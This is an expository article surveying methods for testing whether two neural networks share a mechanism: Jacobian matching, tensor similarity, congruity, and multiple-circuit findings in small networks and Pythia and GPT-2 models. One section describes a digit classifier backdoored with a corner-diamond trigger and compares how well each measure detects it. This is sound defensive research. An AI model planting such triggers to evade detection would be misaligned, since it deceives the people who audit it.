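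The units that matched neurons were also more reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed, about half or more of the units that appeared in both runs matched neurons. In transcoders with a million units, only about 22,000 appeared in both runs, which suggests that the remaining units may be a poor guide to the layer's mechanism. But if Olah is right that a perfect match isn't the goal, we can't tell from a score of 0.3 how much of the transcoder is wrong. The comparison also covers only slopes, not how the layer and its transcoder respond to interventions. Shabalin and Piotrowski did intervene on units in a separate test of addition in a Llama model, where removing the contributions of units that matched neurons cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

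A more basic limit is that Jacobian matching can reveal that two functions differ near a test input, but it can't distinguish two ways of computing the same function. If two networks agree on every input near $x$, they have the same Jacobian at $x$, however they compute their outputs. An earlier section gave two three-unit networks, $f$ and $g$, that agree everywhere even though no reordering or rescaling matches their weights. At (1, 1), $f$ has two active units with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and $g$ has one with (1, 1), but both Jacobians are (1, 1).

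### Tensor similarity

Jacobian matching still requires someone to choose the inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid this with *tensor similarity*, which compares two networks over all inputs using only their weights. It requires networks built from polynomials. Their basic component is the *bilinear layer*:

$$D\big((Lx) \odot (Rx)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs, where an ordinary unit would apply ReLU to one. Adding a constant 1 to the inputs allows linear and constant terms too.

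Multiplying out the brackets gives a polynomial, and its table of coefficients (a *tensor*) describes the whole function. For example, one network might have a single hidden unit that computes $(x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2)$. Another might have two hidden units that compute $x_1 \cdot x_1$ and $x_2 \cdot x_2$, with outgoing weights 1 and −1. Their tables of coefficients for the products $x_j x_k$ are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

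Since $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are the same number, only the average of the two off-diagonal entries affects the output. Replacing both entries with their average, 0, is called *symmetrisation*, and it turns the first table into the second. Both networks therefore compute $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, although they have different numbers of hidden units, so no reordering could align them.

Differences in the order and scale of hidden units disappear even earlier. The table adds up the units' contributions, so their order doesn't matter, and each contribution is a product of weights in which the scaling factors cancel.

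The similarity score is a cosine similarity between the symmetrised tables, with a choice of how much each coefficient counts. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues choose the weighting so that the score reflects the networks' outputs on random inputs from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). For networks with only squared and product terms, let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the two tables for output $k$. Then

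$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_k A_k(x)\,B_k(x)\Big] = \sum_k \Big[2\operatorname{tr}(A_k B_k) + \operatorname{tr}(A_k)\operatorname{tr}(B_k)\Big],$$

where $A_k(x)$ is the network's output and the entries of $x$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The left side is an average over infinitely many inputs, and the right side uses only the weights. Dividing by the square roots of the same quantity for A with itself and B with itself gives a score between −1 and 1. For $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ and $x_1^2$, the score is $2/\sqrt{4 \times 3}$, or about 0.58.

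If the score is 1, the two functions are the same up to a positive factor. Two classifiers therefore count as identical even if one's logits are all twice the other's, which makes it more confident in its answers.

The full table quickly becomes too large to write down. Three bilinear layers with 128 inputs give a polynomial of degree 8, with about $8 \times 10^{16}$ coefficients per output. The method therefore works through the layers one at a time, symmetrising each separately. In a forum post about the paper, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe the result as a very tight approximation.

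### Finding a backdoor without the trigger

The digit classifier described in the first section learned to answer "9" whenever an image had a small black diamond in one corner. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. To see which similarity measures detected the change, the researchers compared saved copies of the network from before and after the poisoned training. For each measure, they took the average similarity between copies from the same period and subtracted the average similarity between copies from different periods, so a higher number means a clearer separation.

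| What the measure compares | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on poisoned images worked best, but it required already knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needed no images. According to the forum post, choosing the "9" output does use knowledge of the attack, but one could use the weights to trace the change to particular outputs, which would be mostly "9", with some effect on "4".

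The score of 0.15 for raw weights makes that measure look better than it would on independently trained networks. All the copies came from one continuous training run, so their units stayed in the same order, which doesn't happen when networks are trained independently. The paper's other experiments, including one on a two-layer transformer trained on text, also compare copies from a single run. The mathematics applies to separately trained networks too, but these experiments don't test how informative the score is for them. Two such networks will almost never score exactly 1, and nobody has established what a score of, say, 0.6 implies about their mechanisms.

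The method's main limitation is that it only works on polynomial networks. ReLU and softmax aren't polynomials, so it can't compare most existing networks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that polynomial versions of transformers perform comparably to standard ones and could replace them. They also argue that these versions are useful for testing interpretability methods even if they don't replace standard transformers.

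Another objection, from a commenter on the forum post, was that almost all possible inputs to a language model are random strings, so differences on meaningless text could dominate the score. One of the researchers replied that sensitivity to random strings was "a feature (not a bug)", and that users can change the weighting to reflect a dataset they care about. Both answers are reasonable, but weighting the score towards ordinary data makes it more relevant to normal use and less likely to reveal a backdoor that ordinary data never trigger.

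Like Jacobian matching, tensor similarity cannot distinguish networks that compute the same function through different steps. It gives a score of 1 to the two networks that compute $x_1^2 - x_2^2$, although one multiplies a sum by a difference and the other subtracts one square from another. Anyone who regards these as different mechanisms needs a test that compares the intermediate steps.

### Congruity

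Sun and Toneva developed such a test, called *congruity*. It asks whether two networks share an interpretation, meaning a high-level algorithm that describes their computation, without requiring anyone to find out what the algorithm is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so the test samples some:

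1. Find components of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Alter those components to create variants of network A and of network B. Each variant should keep its original's interpretation.
3. Take two variants of A and one of B. Check whether the hidden activations of the first A variant are at least as close to those of the second A variant as to those of the B variant.
4. Do the same with two variants of B and one of A.
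5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.

The distance in step 3 measures how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's, in both directions, so reorderings and rotations do not affect the result.

If A and B share an interpretation, a variant of A should be no closer to another variant of A than to a variant of B, so each check should succeed about half the time. Let $s$ be the total number of successes in $n$ rounds of two checks. Then

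$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right| .$$

With 10 rounds, 10 successes out of 20 give a congruity of 1, 17 successes give 0.3, and 20 successes give 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on six algorithms they had written by hand for recognising rearrangements of the numbers 1 to 10. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. One replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are equal.

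Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms. The variants had between two and six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048, so the test wasn't just grouping networks of similar size. The 0.43 average also seems right for algorithms that share their first step and then diverge.

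Sun and Toneva then compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and the Pythia models another. To create variants, they took attention heads outside the known circuit and replaced their activations with those from a sentence with the names swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

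This agrees with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in their training data and architecture, which could lower the congruity between them even if their circuits were the same. Two of the Pythia models had unexpectedly high congruity with GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why. The tests on hand-written algorithms are better evidence for the method because the correct answer is known.

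The result also depends on which components the researchers alter. This choice sets the level of detail at which the test compares algorithms, and altering an important component by mistake would produce variants that no longer work the same way. Choosing the components is easier than finding a complete circuit because standard methods can score components one by one, but it still requires access to both networks' internals.

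Sun and Toneva prove that comparing two networks' mechanisms requires a fixed level of description. If any level is allowed, two networks with the same outputs on a task always count as equivalent, because "take the input and return the correct output" describes both. Under that description, the sorting network and the duplicate-finding network have the same mechanism.

### Several explanations of one network

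A single network can have more than one explanation, even at a fixed level of description. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every part of the network connecting the inputs to the output.

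One study found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, there were about 536 ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each unit in a circuit so that the gates were consistent with the activations.

One reason for this is that the same unit can count as different logic gates, depending on which activations are treated as "true". Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if activations above 0.5 count as "true", and AND if only those above 1.5 do. Part of this ambiguity comes from describing the unit only in terms of logic gates, because a description that also allowed numbers could cover both cases by saying that the unit adds its inputs. But this doesn't explain why so many different circuits work.

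Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units in a network that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. To test each algorithm, they changed an intermediate value in it, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to assign their intermediate values to groups of units, so the test did not determine which algorithm the network used.

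As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

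The phrase "the same mechanism" is ambiguous when more than one explanation fits a network. Suppose explanations 1 and 2 fit network A, 2 and 3 fit network B, and 3 and 4 fit network C. If sharing one explanation is enough, B has the same mechanism as both A and C, but A and C have different mechanisms. If two networks must share every explanation, all three have different mechanisms. Sun and Toneva cite the result that several explanations can fit one network as their reason for comparing whole sets of implementations instead of individual circuits.

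Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is good enough to predict and control the network. For those who want a unique explanation, they recommend stricter criteria, such as accounting for every part of the network that an explanation leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one.

### Alternative circuits in language models

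Researchers have since found similar ambiguity in language models. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction three times.

The circuits contained different connections, even when the extraction was repeated with equally common tokens. But circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a difference in mechanism, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. The tests found two different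 mechanisms in these transformers.

Two networks could therefore have the same mechanism even if researchers extract different circuits from them. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own alternative circuits weren't functionally interchangeable, so interchangeability needs to be tested in each case.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a model a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*. The answer to the intermediate step is "Simba", and the model's final answer was "Scar". Yavuz then replaced the activations of 12 chosen neurons with their values from the question about the intermediate step, which shifted the model's preference from "Scar" to "Simba". Across three models, this worked on 28 of 32 such riddles. For 17 of those 28, either of two non-overlapping sets of neurons was enough to shift the preference. Neurons that can change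 an answer therefore aren't necessarily the only ones responsible for it.

The result can also depend on the kind of intervention. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, but replacing their activations with values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no evidence that they held information about the particular city. If two networks both had such neurons, someone who only set them to zero might conclude that both networks store the answer there.

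### Choosing a test

The tests differ in what researchers must decide in advance, what they need, and what they can overlook.

| Test | Fixed in advance | Needs | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation error | The inputs, and whether to allow a linear map | Activations from both networks | Differences on other inputs |
| Jacobian matching | The inputs | Derivatives, and matching input and output coordinates | Differences far from those inputs, and different ways of computing one function |
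| Tensor similarity | How much each kind of input counts | The weights of two polynomial networks | Differences in overall scale, and different ways of computing one function |
| Congruity | The task and the level of description | Components that can change without affecting behaviour | Differences on other tasks, or in steps that leave the activations linearly related |

Jacobians can be compared directly only when their inputs and outputs use the same coordinates. A transcoder meets this requirement because its inputs and outputs have the same coordinates as those of the layer it replaces. Two independently trained image classifiers share only their pixels and categories, so researchers can compare the Jacobians of the whole networks, but they would have to align the hidden units before comparing hidden layers, which is the original matching problem. Congruity avoids this step by fitting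 a linear map between the activations.

If two networks have different Jacobians at some input, they compute different functions, and their outputs must differ on some nearby inputs. Low congruity, however, doesn't imply that two functions differ. The sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms had a congruity of almost zero, yet correct versions of both give the same answer on every list.
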